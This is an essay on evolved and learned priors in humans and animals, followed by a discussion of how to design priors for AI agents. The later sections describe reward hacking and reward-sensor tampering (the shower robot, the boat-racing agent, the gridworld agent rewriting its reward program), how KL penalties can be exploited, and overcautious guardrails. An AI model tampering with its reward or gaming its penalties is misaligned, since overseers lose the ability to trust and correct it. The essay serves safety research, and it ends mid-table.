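Suppose a catcher starts to move when she thinks the ball will arrive in 0.2 seconds. If she wrongly allows for gravity, she starts when the ball is about 20 centimetres too far away. This makes her 0.07 seconds early for a ball moving at 2.7 metres per second, and 0.28 seconds early for one moving at 0.7 metres per second. The astronauts could watch the ball all the way, so they had time to correct themselves. *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans* calls their errors striking, because people can judge constant speed reliably by sight and manage well with balls that move horizontally.

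A simple Bayesian model explains why the expectation changes so slowly. A person's estimate is an average of what she expects and what she senses, each weighted by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. Suppose she expects 1g with a standard deviation of 0.1g, while her visual estimate is 0g with a standard deviation of 0.5g. The precisions are 100 and 4, so her combined estimate is 100/104, or about 0.96g. She would need 25 independent observations of this quality to lower it to 0.5g. With a prior standard deviation of 0.01g, she would need 2,500.

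People may also learn to cope without changing the prior. In ground-based experiments by Myrka Zago and colleagues, volunteers punched a ball that dropped behind a screen, while an image on the screen showed it falling either normally or at constant speed. With constant-speed balls, they improved over five or six attempts, then stopped improving before they reached their normal performance. If they had revised their expectation of gravity, their timing with normal balls should have got worse, but it didn't. They may have waited longer before moving, which left less of the ball's path to predict. Critics pointed out that the real ball arrived faster than its image, so in the slowest trials volunteers had 24 milliseconds to hit it, rather than the 214 the image suggested. But volunteers also moved too early in the fastest trials, where this mismatch almost disappeared.

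The evidence that people inherit an expectation of 1g is weak. Infants expect falling objects to speed up at seven months but not at five, which could reflect either learning or maturation. Jörges and López-Moliner think the prior comes from years of experience. Newborns prefer to look at upright moving stick figures, so they may inherit some sensitivity to how gravity shapes the movement of animals, though not necessarily of falling balls.

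Nautilus' *The Ghost of Microgravity in Astronauts' Brains* (2026) describes a study in which astronauts also gripped objects harder than necessary in orbit, made similar errors after landing and then readjusted. The researchers think the astronauts were guarding against accidents. If so, the tight grip was the kind of precaution that error management theory predicts, one that does little harm if it isn't needed, and it doesn't show that they misjudged the forces involved.

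### Acceleration that feels like tilt

An astronaut who moves too early can still catch the ball, but a pilot with a mistaken sense of balance may crash. The otolith organs in the inner ear respond to the combined force of gravity and acceleration. According to *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation*, their signals alone can't distinguish a tilted head from sustained acceleration in a straight line.

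Suppose a pilot takes off on a dark night and accelerates forwards at 0.2g. Gravity and the acceleration together press her down and back into her seat, at an angle of about 11° from the vertical. Leaning back by 11° in a stationary chair would feel almost the same. If she attributes the force to tilt, she will think the aircraft's nose is 11° higher than it is, and she may push it down towards the ground. This is the somatogravic illusion, and *Learning capabilities to resolve tilt-translation ambiguity in goldfish* reports that it has caused many fatal accidents.

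What the pilot feels is about equally likely whether she is tilting back or speeding up, so which one she believes depends on her prior. For an animal on foot, tilt is the right answer. A runner who kept accelerating at 0.2g for ten seconds would reach about 70 kilometres per hour, so our ancestors never felt a force like this for long unless they were tilted.

In 2007 Jean Laurens and Jacques Droulez published a Bayesian model of balance in which large accelerations and fast rotations of the head have low prior probabilities. A simplified version shows how this produces the illusion. Suppose that tilts typically produce a backward pull of around 0.2g and sustained accelerations one of around 0.05g. If these figures are the standard deviations of two bell curves centred on zero, the best estimate divides the pull in proportion to their squares:

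share attributed to tilt = 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.05²) = 94%

Brief accelerations can be much stronger. If their standard deviation is 0.5g, the share attributed to tilt falls to 14%. This matches experiments in which people move from side to side in the dark. They correctly feel that they are moving when they complete more than four cycles a second, but feel that they are tilting when each cycle takes longer than 20 seconds.

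The inner ear also has semicircular canals, which detect the rotation that occurs when a head tilts. But *Multisensory Integration and Internal Models for Sensing Gravity Effects in Primates* explains that the canals don't measure steady rotation reliably, so the pilot could have tilted slowly without a clear signal from them. A related model in *Explaining attractive and repulsive biases in the subjective visual vertical* combines noisy otolith signals with a prior that the head is upright, and addresses the errors people make when they try to set a line vertical in the dark.

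Better evidence weakens the illusion. *The role of vision in sensory integration models for predicting motion perception* cites an experiment in which the illusion was weaker when people could see a horizon. In cloud or darkness, a pilot has only her instruments to rely on, and if she ignores them, she may not discover her mistake before she crashes.

Humans inherit the organs that create the ambiguity, but it is less clear whether they inherit the prior that resolves it. Monkeys' reflexive eye movements follow a similar pattern, which suggests an evolutionarily old mechanism. But monkeys also grow up without long accelerations, so they too could learn the prior from experience.

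### Where the light comes from

People judge the shape of a shaded surface partly by assuming that light comes from above. A grey disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a dent. If the light came from a lamp on the floor, both judgements would be wrong.

To test whether chickens learn to assume that light comes from above, Wayne Hershberger raised them in cages lit from below. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, reports that they still behaved as if light came from above. This is strong evidence that chickens inherit the expectation, since these had only experienced light from below.

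*Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* (Adams, Graf and Ernst, 2004) describes an attempt to change adults' expectation that light comes from above. Volunteers first judged by sight whether shapes were bumps or dents. They then trained with shapes they could also feel, and touch confirmed that the light was coming from the side. When they saw the original images again, they judged them as though they expected light from nearer that side. The shift carried over to a different task, judging which side of an object was lighter.

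Colombo concludes that the human prior isn't innate if "innate" means developing the same way whatever the environment. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people acquire the prior entirely by learning. Selection could have provided a starting point that touch then adjusts. Studies show that between four and twelve, children come to rely less on an assumption that shapes bulge outwards and more on the assumption that light comes from above, which fits either view.

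The light prior is also easy to overrule. Yaniv Morgenstern's group found that barely visible shadows could outweigh it. *Where is the light* (2009) estimated the priors of individual observers and found that each peaked above and to the left but gave some weight to every direction. These priors satisfy Cromwell's rule, so a little good evidence could change the observers' minds.

### Heights

Misjudging a bump rarely harms anyone, but a fall can kill a person before they can learn to avoid drops. In 1960 Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described a glass-topped table, now known as the visual cliff, that they built to test whether infants avoid drops. On one side a checked pattern lay directly beneath the glass, and on the other it lay on the floor about a metre below. They placed 36 infants aged 6 to 14 months on a board across the middle, and each mother called her child from one side and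 then the other. All 27 infants who left the board crawled onto the shallow side at least once, but only three crawled over the apparent drop.

Day-old chicks also avoided the deep side, as did young goats and lambs that could barely stand. These animals had had almost no chance to learn about falling, so the evidence for an inherited response is strong in these species. The human infants were old enough to crawl and might already have learned to avoid drops.

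Joseph Campos and his colleagues lowered younger babies onto the deep side and found that their hearts slowed, which usually indicates interest. Babies' hearts were more likely to speed up, as they do in fear, if the babies had some experience of crawling, or if they couldn't crawl but had moved around in wheeled walkers. Karen Adolph's experiments suggest that infants have to learn about drops again when they start to walk. Experienced crawlers stop at a dangerous edge, but many new walkers of the same age step straight over it, and an experimenter has to catch them.

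Some evidence supports the other side. In a long-running study in Dunedin, New Zealand, Richie Poulton and colleagues found that 18-year-olds who feared heights were less likely than others to have had a serious fall between the ages of five and nine. If bad experiences caused the fear, they should have been more likely to have had one. But children who are already afraid of heights probably climb less and so fall less, which would explain the result whether their fear was inherited or learned in some other way.

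Infants can learn from their mother's expression that a drop is dangerous, without falling. James Sorce and colleagues placed one-year-olds at the edge of a shallower visual cliff and asked their mothers to smile or look frightened. Fourteen of the 19 whose mothers smiled crossed the glass, and none of the 17 whose mothers looked frightened did.

### Snakes and flowers

Rhesus monkeys in the wild are afraid of snakes, but most of those raised in laboratories are not. In experiments published in 1989 and 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised monkeys a film of another monkey reacting with terror to a snake, edited so that the monkey seemed to be afraid of a toy snake in one version and artificial flowers in another. Monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. Monkeys also learned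 to fear a toy crocodile in this way, but not a toy rabbit.

When the reward was food, the monkeys learned about images of flowers as easily as images of snakes, so they could tell the flowers apart from other things. Their bias was specific to fear, and they had no earlier experience of snakes that could explain it. This is good evidence that monkeys inherit something about snakes, though the groups were small and toy snakes differ from flowers in more ways than resembling an animal that has long killed monkeys.

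Monkeys could inherit different priors about different dangers. Suppose a monkey starts with a 5% suspicion that snakes are dangerous and a 0.1% suspicion that flowers are. Suppose also that other monkeys are 20 times as likely to show terror at something dangerous as at something harmless. After one film of a monkey terrified by a snake, the viewer's suspicion of snakes rises to 51%, but an equivalent film about flowers raises its suspicion of them only to 2%. A monkey with these priors learns quickly about snakes, an ancient danger, without being bitten. If flowers became deadly, it would need much more evidence to learn to avoid them.

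Researchers disagree about what humans inherit. Arne Öhman and Susan Mineka argued in 2001 that people have an evolved fear system that makes them react automatically to threats such as snakes and learn about them very quickly. Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue found no sign that infants were afraid of films of snakes. But the infants looked longer at the snakes when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one, and the voice made no such difference for other animals. DeLoache and LoBue concluded that people are born ready to notice snakes and connect them with fear, but not already afraid of them.

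In 2017 Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues found that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than at pictures of flowers. This shows that spiders aroused the infants, but pupils can widen from interest as well as fear. Quick detection doesn't prove an evolved fear either. In 2006 Isabelle Blanchette found that adults could pick out guns and syringes among other objects at least as quickly as snakes and spiders, even though guns and syringes are too recent for people to have evolved to detect them.

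An innate readiness to learn to fear snakes fits this evidence better than an innate fear does. It explains why laboratory monkeys are calm around snakes until they see another monkey panic, and why they don't learn to fear flowers in the same way. But this readiness protects a monkey or a child only if somebody nearby is already afraid, and nobody would be in a group that had lived without snakes for several generations. The fear can also be self-confirming, much like the beliefs about the river in Babylon, because someone who runs from every snake never discovers which ones are harmless.

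### Rare events that people experience or read about

Many dangers give no hint of what to fear, and people can judge them only by how often they occur. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa a set of choices between gambles. Half of them read the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could press them as often as they liked to see what each one paid, before making a single choice for real money. There were six problems, and 25 students in each group answered each one. Four of them offered a gamble or a certain result:

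| Choice | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a certain loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |

In each case, students who had sampled the options chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

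The main reason was that the students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 presses. Small samples underrepresent a rare event more often than they overrepresent it. If 1,000 people each press a button 20 times, and each press has a 10% chance of paying out, the average is two payouts, but about 392 people will see fewer than two and only about 323 will see more. In the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who had seen that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

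Someone with a suitable prior could have made better use of a small sample. In the second problem, the typical student pressed the risky button seven times, and 18 of the 25 never saw the prize of 32. If a student had known that the button might pay 32, and had thought every possible chance of this equally likely, then after seven presses without a prize, Laplace's rule would have given the next press a 1 in 9 chance of paying out. She would then have valued the gamble at about 3.6, which is more than the certain 3 and close to its real value of 3.2. But the students hadn't been told that such a prize existed, and it is hard to reserve credence for a particular outcome one has never thought of.

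Later studies have also found a gap between the two groups, though usually a smaller one. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points, but it was about 20 when one option was certain and nearly zero when both were risky. Where people themselves chose when to stop sampling, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

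Small samples don't explain the whole gap, since experiments that reduced or removed the sampling error still found an average gap of 14.8 points. Hertwig and colleagues suspected that people give too much weight to what they saw last, because the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of choices and the first half only 59%. But only ten of the 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed found this effect. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* offers another explanation, that people who read the odds give a rare outcome more weight simply because it was mentioned. The gap also isn't limited to rare outcomes. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found one when the outcomes were equally likely.

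There is little reason to think that people neglect rare events because of an evolved prior about them. Any animal that relies on its last few visits to a food source would behave as if it underestimated rare events, and foraging bumblebees do. An evolved response to written odds is even less likely. Mathematicians worked out the basic principles of probability in the 1650s, about 15 generations ago, whereas the trait with a 0.1% advantage in the last section needed about 9,200 generations to spread. Spoken warnings are far older, so selection could have shaped how people react to stories about danger, but these gambling experiments can't show whether it did.

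The difference between experience and description matters outside the laboratory too. Hertwig and colleagues mention a childhood vaccine that causes a seizure in about one child in 14,000. A doctor who had vaccinated 1,000 children would have a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure, while a parent who looked up the side effects would read about seizures straight away. They could easily disagree about the vaccine even though both had accurate information.

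Experience can also make people calm about a danger they haven't experienced. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) retells a visitor's account of a hotel breakfast in Seoul, where the other guests ignored the news that North Korea had just fired a missile. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020. South Koreans could reasonably conclude that the next test would be harmless, but harmless tests are little evidence of what would happen in a war. But South Korea reacted quickly to COVID-19, which many observers attributed to its bad experience in 2015 with MERS, another coronavirus.

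People's responses to real disasters don't neatly follow the laboratory pattern. *High impact low probability events* notes that homeowners in flood-prone places often don't buy insurance, and that people tend to overestimate similar risks after a catastrophe. *Kahneman's Insights for Climate Risks* cites a Swiss study in which people gave the probability of floods too much weight. It also cites a Dutch study in which floods were very improbable and people may have given that probability too little weight. One explanation is that people ignore a risk if it falls below some threshold of concern, like the cut-off that could kill the forager.

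### Recurrent, rare and new conditions compared

| Case | Was the condition recurrent and deadly in the past? | Is it new? | Does feedback arrive in time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching in orbit | No | Yes | Yes, on every catch | Early movements for at least 15 days, but successful catches |
| Acceleration in cloud | No | Yes | Only from instruments | Sometimes fatal |
| Light from the side | Recurrent but rarely deadly | No | Yes, by touch | The prior shifts during training |
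| A steep drop | Yes | No, apart from the glass | Not from a fatal fall | Most crawling infants avoid it, but many new walkers don't |
| A snake | Yes | No | Not from a fatal bite, but others' fear can warn in time | Monkeys learn the fear quickly |
| Rare outcomes in a gamble | Not this one | Yes | Often not, in a small sample | People neglect what they haven't seen |

The evidence for inherited protection is best for heights and snakes, the two dangers that were recurrent and deadly, although most of it comes from other animals. Even for these dangers, a young human or monkey apparently has to learn from experience or from a frightened companion before that protection is complete.

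New conditions did not always cause harm. Infants who refused to crawl over solid glass made a mistake, but it did them little harm. The astronauts' expectation was wrong on every throw, yet they still caught the ball because they could see it coming. The pilot is in more danger because what she feels fits the familiar explanation and the true one equally well, and without a horizon or instruments she can't discover her error until it is too late. These cases suggest that an old prior is most dangerous in a new condition when the evidence can't expose the error before the harm is done.

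Timely feedback limited the harm, but it didn't always change the prior. People shifted their expectations about light after training by touch, yet astronauts still anticipated gravity after two weeks in orbit. The gravity prior may be much stronger. The astronauts also had little need to change it, since they were catching the ball anyway.

These experiments concerned falls and snakebites, which many generations of primates had faced, and weightlessness and flight, which were new to primates. None involved a deadly condition that returns only once in hundreds of generations. The earlier calculations about how long a population keeps its protection against a rare disaster are therefore untested in humans, and no ethical experiment could test them directly.

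Flight instructors can't remove the prior behind the somatogravic illusion, and pilots who know about the illusion still feel it. Instructors therefore teach pilots to trust the artificial horizon on the instrument panel over their own sense of balance. A trained pilot in cloud may feel certain that the nose is too high but follow the instrument and not lower it.

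## Whether a designer can write down a good prior

Flight instructors have to work around a prior that they cannot change. The designer of an artificial agent seems better placed, because she can choose its prior before it has seen any evidence. She could give very little weight to any hypothesis that is both dangerous and irrefutable, such as that leaving the usual routine leads to hell. The agent would then be free of absurd fears from the start, without needing generations of natural selection to remove them.

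A designer cannot write down a good prior by assigning weights to hypotheses one by one. There are infinitely many, and whether it is dangerous to believe one often depends on whether it is true. Believing the drought hypothesis makes the forager miss good meals if the berries are always safe, but saves her life if they are not. The designer therefore needs a general rule for assigning weights, and the usual candidate is to give simpler hypotheses more weight.

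### No language is neutral

Solomonoff's universal prior gives simpler hypotheses more weight. The designer writes each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the observations it predicts, and gives a program of k bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in 1,000, and a 30-bit program about one in a billion. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

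These lengths depend on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language with a one-symbol command for "the berry destroys souls". But the invariance theorem limits how much the lengths can differ, because any general-purpose language can run programs from any other with the help of a translator. If the translator takes 100 bits, no hypothesis is more than 100 bits longer in the new language than in the old one.

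A difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, but it does limited harm to a learner that only makes predictions. Suppose the learner predicts a series of yes-or-no results by choosing the answer with more weight behind it, and drops every hypothesis that fails. Each mistake then removes at least half of the remaining weight. The true hypothesis never fails, so its weight of 2⁻ᵏ remains, and the learner can make at most k mistakes. If the other language makes the true hypothesis 100 bits longer, the limit rises to k + 100. The extra 100 mistakes hardly matter over a million results, but a limit above 100 guarantees nothing to a learner that will see only 50.

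No such limit holds for an agent that acts, as the dogmatic prior showed. Leike and Hutter also constructed an indifference prior, which gives the agent no reason to prefer any action to any other. Their agent lives for m steps and chooses between two actions at each. In their invented language, every program begins with a key of m bits. At each step the machine looks up the next bit of the key and swaps the agent's two actions if that bit is 1. The rest of the program then runs as usual. All keys are equally long, so they have the same weight.

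Suppose a root is worth 0.3 to the forager and a berry 0.8. With this prior, she thinks reaching for the berry is equally likely to get her the berry or the root, so either choice has an expected value of 0.55. She may learn from today's meal whether today's actions were swapped, but a separate bit determines whether tomorrow's are. She therefore never gains a reason to prefer one action, so every policy is optimal by her own estimate and her behaviour depends entirely on how she breaks ties.

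A designer might try to exclude such languages as unnatural by checking whether the translators between them and an ordinary language are long. The indifference language needs up to m bits to run ordinary programs, so the test would probably catch it for an agent that lives for a million steps. The test works badly against dogmatic priors. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a language that makes an agent keep following a policy until its value falls to 0.1 needs at most four extra bits to run ordinary programs, and lowering that value to 0.001 raises the limit only to ten. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the policy, and "do nothing" has a short description. The test also requires someone to choose a reference language.

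In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid having to choose a universal machine. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with a preference for those that a short translator program could simulate, and looked for a stable distribution over the machines, but none exists.

The designer could instead give up on simplicity and treat all possibilities alike. David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, published in 1997, show that every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Similar reasoning applies to learning. Suppose a forager will eat ten meals, each good or bad, and its prior gives all 1,024 patterns the same weight. After nine good meals, two patterns remain, one for each outcome of the tenth, so the chance that the tenth will be good is still one-half, and the forager has learned nothing about it from the first nine.

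She therefore needs some bias to learn, and no bias is best in every possible world. But the theorems do not imply that all priors are equally good in this world. Treating all patterns as equally likely is also a prior, and a peculiar one, because it gives most of its probability to worlds that look like the static in Huemer's random images. A designer who believes the world has some regularities has a reason to use a different prior.

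### Whose uncertainty the prior describes

A designer who has chosen a prior cannot use the agent's own expectations to judge how well it is likely to do, because an agent that maximises expected reward is always optimal under its own prior, however bad that prior is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that a prior installed in an agent is part of the algorithm. Since the prior is therefore part of what is being tested, the test should use the uncertainty of the designer or a third party.

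For example, the forager with a 91% weight on hell values a berry at 0.07 and a root at 0.3, so she thinks living on roots is ideal. Suppose her designer is 95% sure that berries are harmless and worth 0.8, and values them at 0 otherwise. The designer then values a berry at 0.76, so by the designer's estimate the forager gives up 0.46 at every meal by choosing a root.

Marklund and colleagues distinguish two sources of the designer's uncertainty. Empirical uncertainty is ignorance of the facts. Specification uncertainty remains even when she knows the facts, because she has not had time to work out how to state them. She could in principle write a program that captured her preferences exactly, but she cannot tell before she starts which program that will be. A designer who writes a prior in an afternoon will therefore leave out things she knows.

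One way to judge a design is to compare the agent's expected performance with two reference values. Baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as replacing a city that a player built in the computer game Minecraft with random blocks. A design counts as more catastrophic the further its expected value falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value. This distinguishes disasters from minor damage, but an average can hide a serious risk. If the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, a design that yields 130 nine times in ten and 0 the tenth time averages 117. It counts as beneficial because its average is above the baseline, although it has a one in ten chance of destroying everything the player built.

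The choice of language matters here too, because Marklund and colleagues define orthogonal value using the simplest distribution over events. They admit that in some languages the simplest Minecraft world could be the best possible city, and they call such languages pathological. That seems fair, but it relies on the same kind of judgement about which languages are natural that Müller tried and failed to express mathematically.

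A test that uses the designer's beliefs can still fail, because an overconfident designer may approve an overconfident agent. But she can ask other people to check her assumptions before she deploys the agent.

### Reward as the task and reward as the signal

The designer also has to tell the agent what to aim for, usually by giving it rewards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. Every reward the robot received before it entered the shower is consistent with the goal being a clean house, and also with the goal being a high reading. In a real case, an agent in a boat-racing game lost every race but scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly.

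Everitt and colleagues give each situation a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and a corruption function that maps the true reward to the observed one. If any corruption function is possible, then for every world there is another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function produces the same observations. A policy that earns 70 points out of 100 in one world earns 30 in the other, and the agent cannot tell which world it is in. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. Without further assumptions, the robot has as much reason to suspect that the reward for baking cakes is false as it has to suspect the shower's reward.

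Fairly generous assumptions do not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues considered worlds with no traps, plenty of good situations and only two corrupt ones. They compared an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward as evidence and maximises its estimate of the true reward. In the worst case, with 100 situations that might be corrupt, both lose 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step. The second agent has the right aim, but it has to settle on whichever observed reward is the best sign of true reward under its prior. If a corrupt situation gives that observed reward, the agent stays there, and nothing it sees afterwards changes its estimate.

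It helps to get information about a situation from outside it. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns the reward for being in the shower only while it is there. A robot could instead ask someone in the kitchen, learn from stories, or receive a careful human evaluation back in the laboratory. If at most q situations distort the robot's information, it can learn all the true rewards as long as it can observe each one either from a situation known to be safe or from more than 2q different situations. In the second case, most of the observations must be correct, so three situations are enough if at most one distorts the information.

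Two places are sometimes enough for the robot to learn what both are worth. Suppose the kitchen and the shower are each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them distorts what the robot learns there. If the robot observes 0 for the kitchen while in the kitchen and 1 for the shower while in the shower, then only the shower, both places or neither could be worth 1. But if it receives the full report "kitchen 0, shower 1" in both places, the report must be true, because a false report would mean that both places distort what it learns.

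Watching people does not always give an agent an outside view. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to infer which of two rooms a person prefers. Whenever the agent is in the second room, she appears to be trying to stay there and succeeding only half the time. She may like the room, or the agent's senses may fail there and she may be trying to leave, also succeeding half the time. Both hypotheses predict everything the agent sees. If its prior favours the hypothesis that its senses work, it will stay in the second room for good, perhaps against her wishes.

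*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) explains how much a designer must supply for an agent to learn her intentions. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the program that calculates rewards wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits the user and she corrects it. The agent can also change the program by stepping on two special squares. An agent that maximises the reward signal makes the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

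A better agent would treat the user's feedback as evidence about what the user wants. This requires a prior over the user's possible intentions and a likelihood for the feedback under each of them. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this likelihood from data, and the designer must write it down. The designer might assume that users act more or less rationally, but that assumption does not describe feedback the agent has tampered with. Everitt and colleagues discuss a way to avoid specifying the likelihood. The agent predicts which reward program the user would have ended up with if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then pursues that reward. The agent can learn how users update the program, as long as they would behave the same way under that policy. The prediction may require a lot of computation.

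Sometimes evidence does separate the two interpretations, but favours the wrong one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare the theory that an entry of "harm" in a system's safety data means harm occurred with the theory that it means somebody recorded harm. If the theories start with equal credence, they still have equal credence after 10,000 correct records. Suppose somebody then gets hurt and the recording fails. The first theory predicted an entry of "harm" and the second predicted none, so the missing entry supports the second. If the system follows the more probable theory, it will stop counting harm that nobody records.

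### A safety guarantee that needs weight on the truth

Bengio and colleagues proposed keeping both theories and trusting the more cautious one. Their guardrail is a separate program that blocks an agent's action when the action's estimated chance of harm is too high. They compare it to a committee whose members have different theories about the world. One member is right, though nobody knows which, so an action is safe enough if even the most worried member thinks it is.

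Listening to every conceivable theory would block everything, so the guardrail consults only the plausible ones. It ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The guarantee is that if

α < δ × prior weight of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory remains on the committee for ever. The true chance of harm is then never higher than the most worried member's estimate. The proof relies on a fact about Bayesian learning: the chance that the true theory's probability will ever fall below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Evidence can mislead a learner about the truth, but it is unlikely to mislead her very badly.

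If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million, a designer who wants to be 99% safe must set α below one in 100 million. Any theory with that much credence can then block an action. If the true theory has a prior weight of zero, no value of α works. With a simplicity prior, she would have to know the length of the true theory's program to choose α, but she needs the guardrail mainly because she doesn't know that program.

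Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a game with ten arms and at most 25 pulls, in which too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. The agents started with equal credence in 1,024 theories, one of which was true, so the experiment's design guaranteed that the condition on the prior was met. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agents rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agents often died. The guardrail also usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

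The threshold for blocking an action must also account for accumulating risk, since an independent 10% risk at each of 25 actions comes to 93% overall. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, as the forager's fear of hell does.

### The price of an open mind

A broad prior is better for the harm bound because it is more likely to include the truth. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) found that the same breadth can make another safety method fail. At the time, developers of the leading language models trained a model to imitate human text, then used reinforcement learning to improve its behaviour, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. The penalty used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is large when the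 resulting agent often does things the imitator would almost never do.

This would work well if the imitator were a perfect copy of a trusted person, because any action she would never take would have probability zero and therefore an infinite penalty. But a real imitator has to predict what she would do in situations it has never seen, and one with a broad prior assigns probability zero to very few actions.

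The proof uses another twin. For each hypothesis about the trusted person, there is a second under which she behaves identically until some unprecedented event E and then follows a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. Describing the second hypothesis takes only Δ extra bits, which cover the event, the goal, a search for the plan and one further number. A simplicity prior therefore gives it at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour before E, so no amount of training data changes the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the imitator must give non-negligible weight to the possibility that the trusted person would now follow the plan. The agent can then follow it for a total penalty of about Δ bits.

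The forager could not rule out that her mother would eat berries in a drought, even if she had only seen her mother eat roots. With a Δ of 20 bits, she would give such a plan a probability of about one in a million. This is harmless if she only samples from her guesses about what her mother would do, since she would almost never pick the plan, but an agent that searches for reward will look for it.

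More training raises Δ by making unprecedented events more complicated to describe, but it does so very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model. An agent played a teacher and got more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. Its KL budget for a whole conversation was 10 or 20 units, where 10 roughly allows behaviour that the imitator would show once in 22,000 conversations. With the larger budget, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Another language model preferred the original imitator's conversations 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000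 would behave like this. Silence used little of the KL budget because it is a simple pattern, and the switch to it counted against the budget only once. The theory also requires that the best plans for gaining reward are usually simple, which the experiment did not test.

A designer could solve this problem by giving the dangerous twins a prior of zero, but she would have to identify them first and might exclude the truth along with them. Cohen and colleagues prefer to keep the broad prior and change how the agent uses it. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis about the trusted person is among the plausible ones, any action that person would never take gets probability zero. The harm bound depends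 on the same condition.

### From guarantees about the truth to guarantees about the posterior

Work since then has moved towards systems that predict without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that weighs many explanations of the data and favours simple ones that fit. A simplicity prior seems well suited to predicting what the system later observes, because the choice of language does limited harm to those predictions. But someone who uses the predictor as a guardrail will ask about actions that the guardrail then blocks. Nobody will see what those actions would have done, so the limit on harm doesn't cover predictions about them.

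Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed the proposal further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want to train the predictor on statements that record who claimed what, so that "somebody said the shower is good" is separate from "the shower is good". The training must never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare and that training does not directly push the predictor towards them.

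This result addresses the risk that a predictor might develop aims of its own, not the risk of a bad prior. Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the Bayesian posterior that the predictor approximates, and acknowledge that this posterior can be mistaken because of a bad prior or too little data. The 2024 bound covered the true chance of harm but held only if the true hypothesis had enough weight. The 2026 bound drops that condition but covers only the harm that the posterior predicts. If the posterior gives the drought hypothesis almost no weight, an honest predictor will report that the berries are safe. Bengio and colleagues also describe what the sorting of statements must achieve but do not yet provide an algorithm for it.

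### Mistakes that somebody can still correct

The best reply to all this is that a designer needs only a prior whose mistakes she can recover from, not a perfect one. Bengio and colleagues' predictor can decline to answer, and Cohen and colleagues' imitator can ask for help. With such an option, she can follow error management theory and favour the less harmful mistake, which is usually too much suspicion.

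Suppose a question to a human costs 1 unit and a disaster costs 10,000. An agent should then ask whenever it thinks the chance of disaster is above one in 10,000. Consider what happens if its suspicions are wrong by a factor of 100:

| Real chance of disaster | The agent's estimate | What it does | Expected cost | Cost with an accurate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | acts | 10 | 1 |
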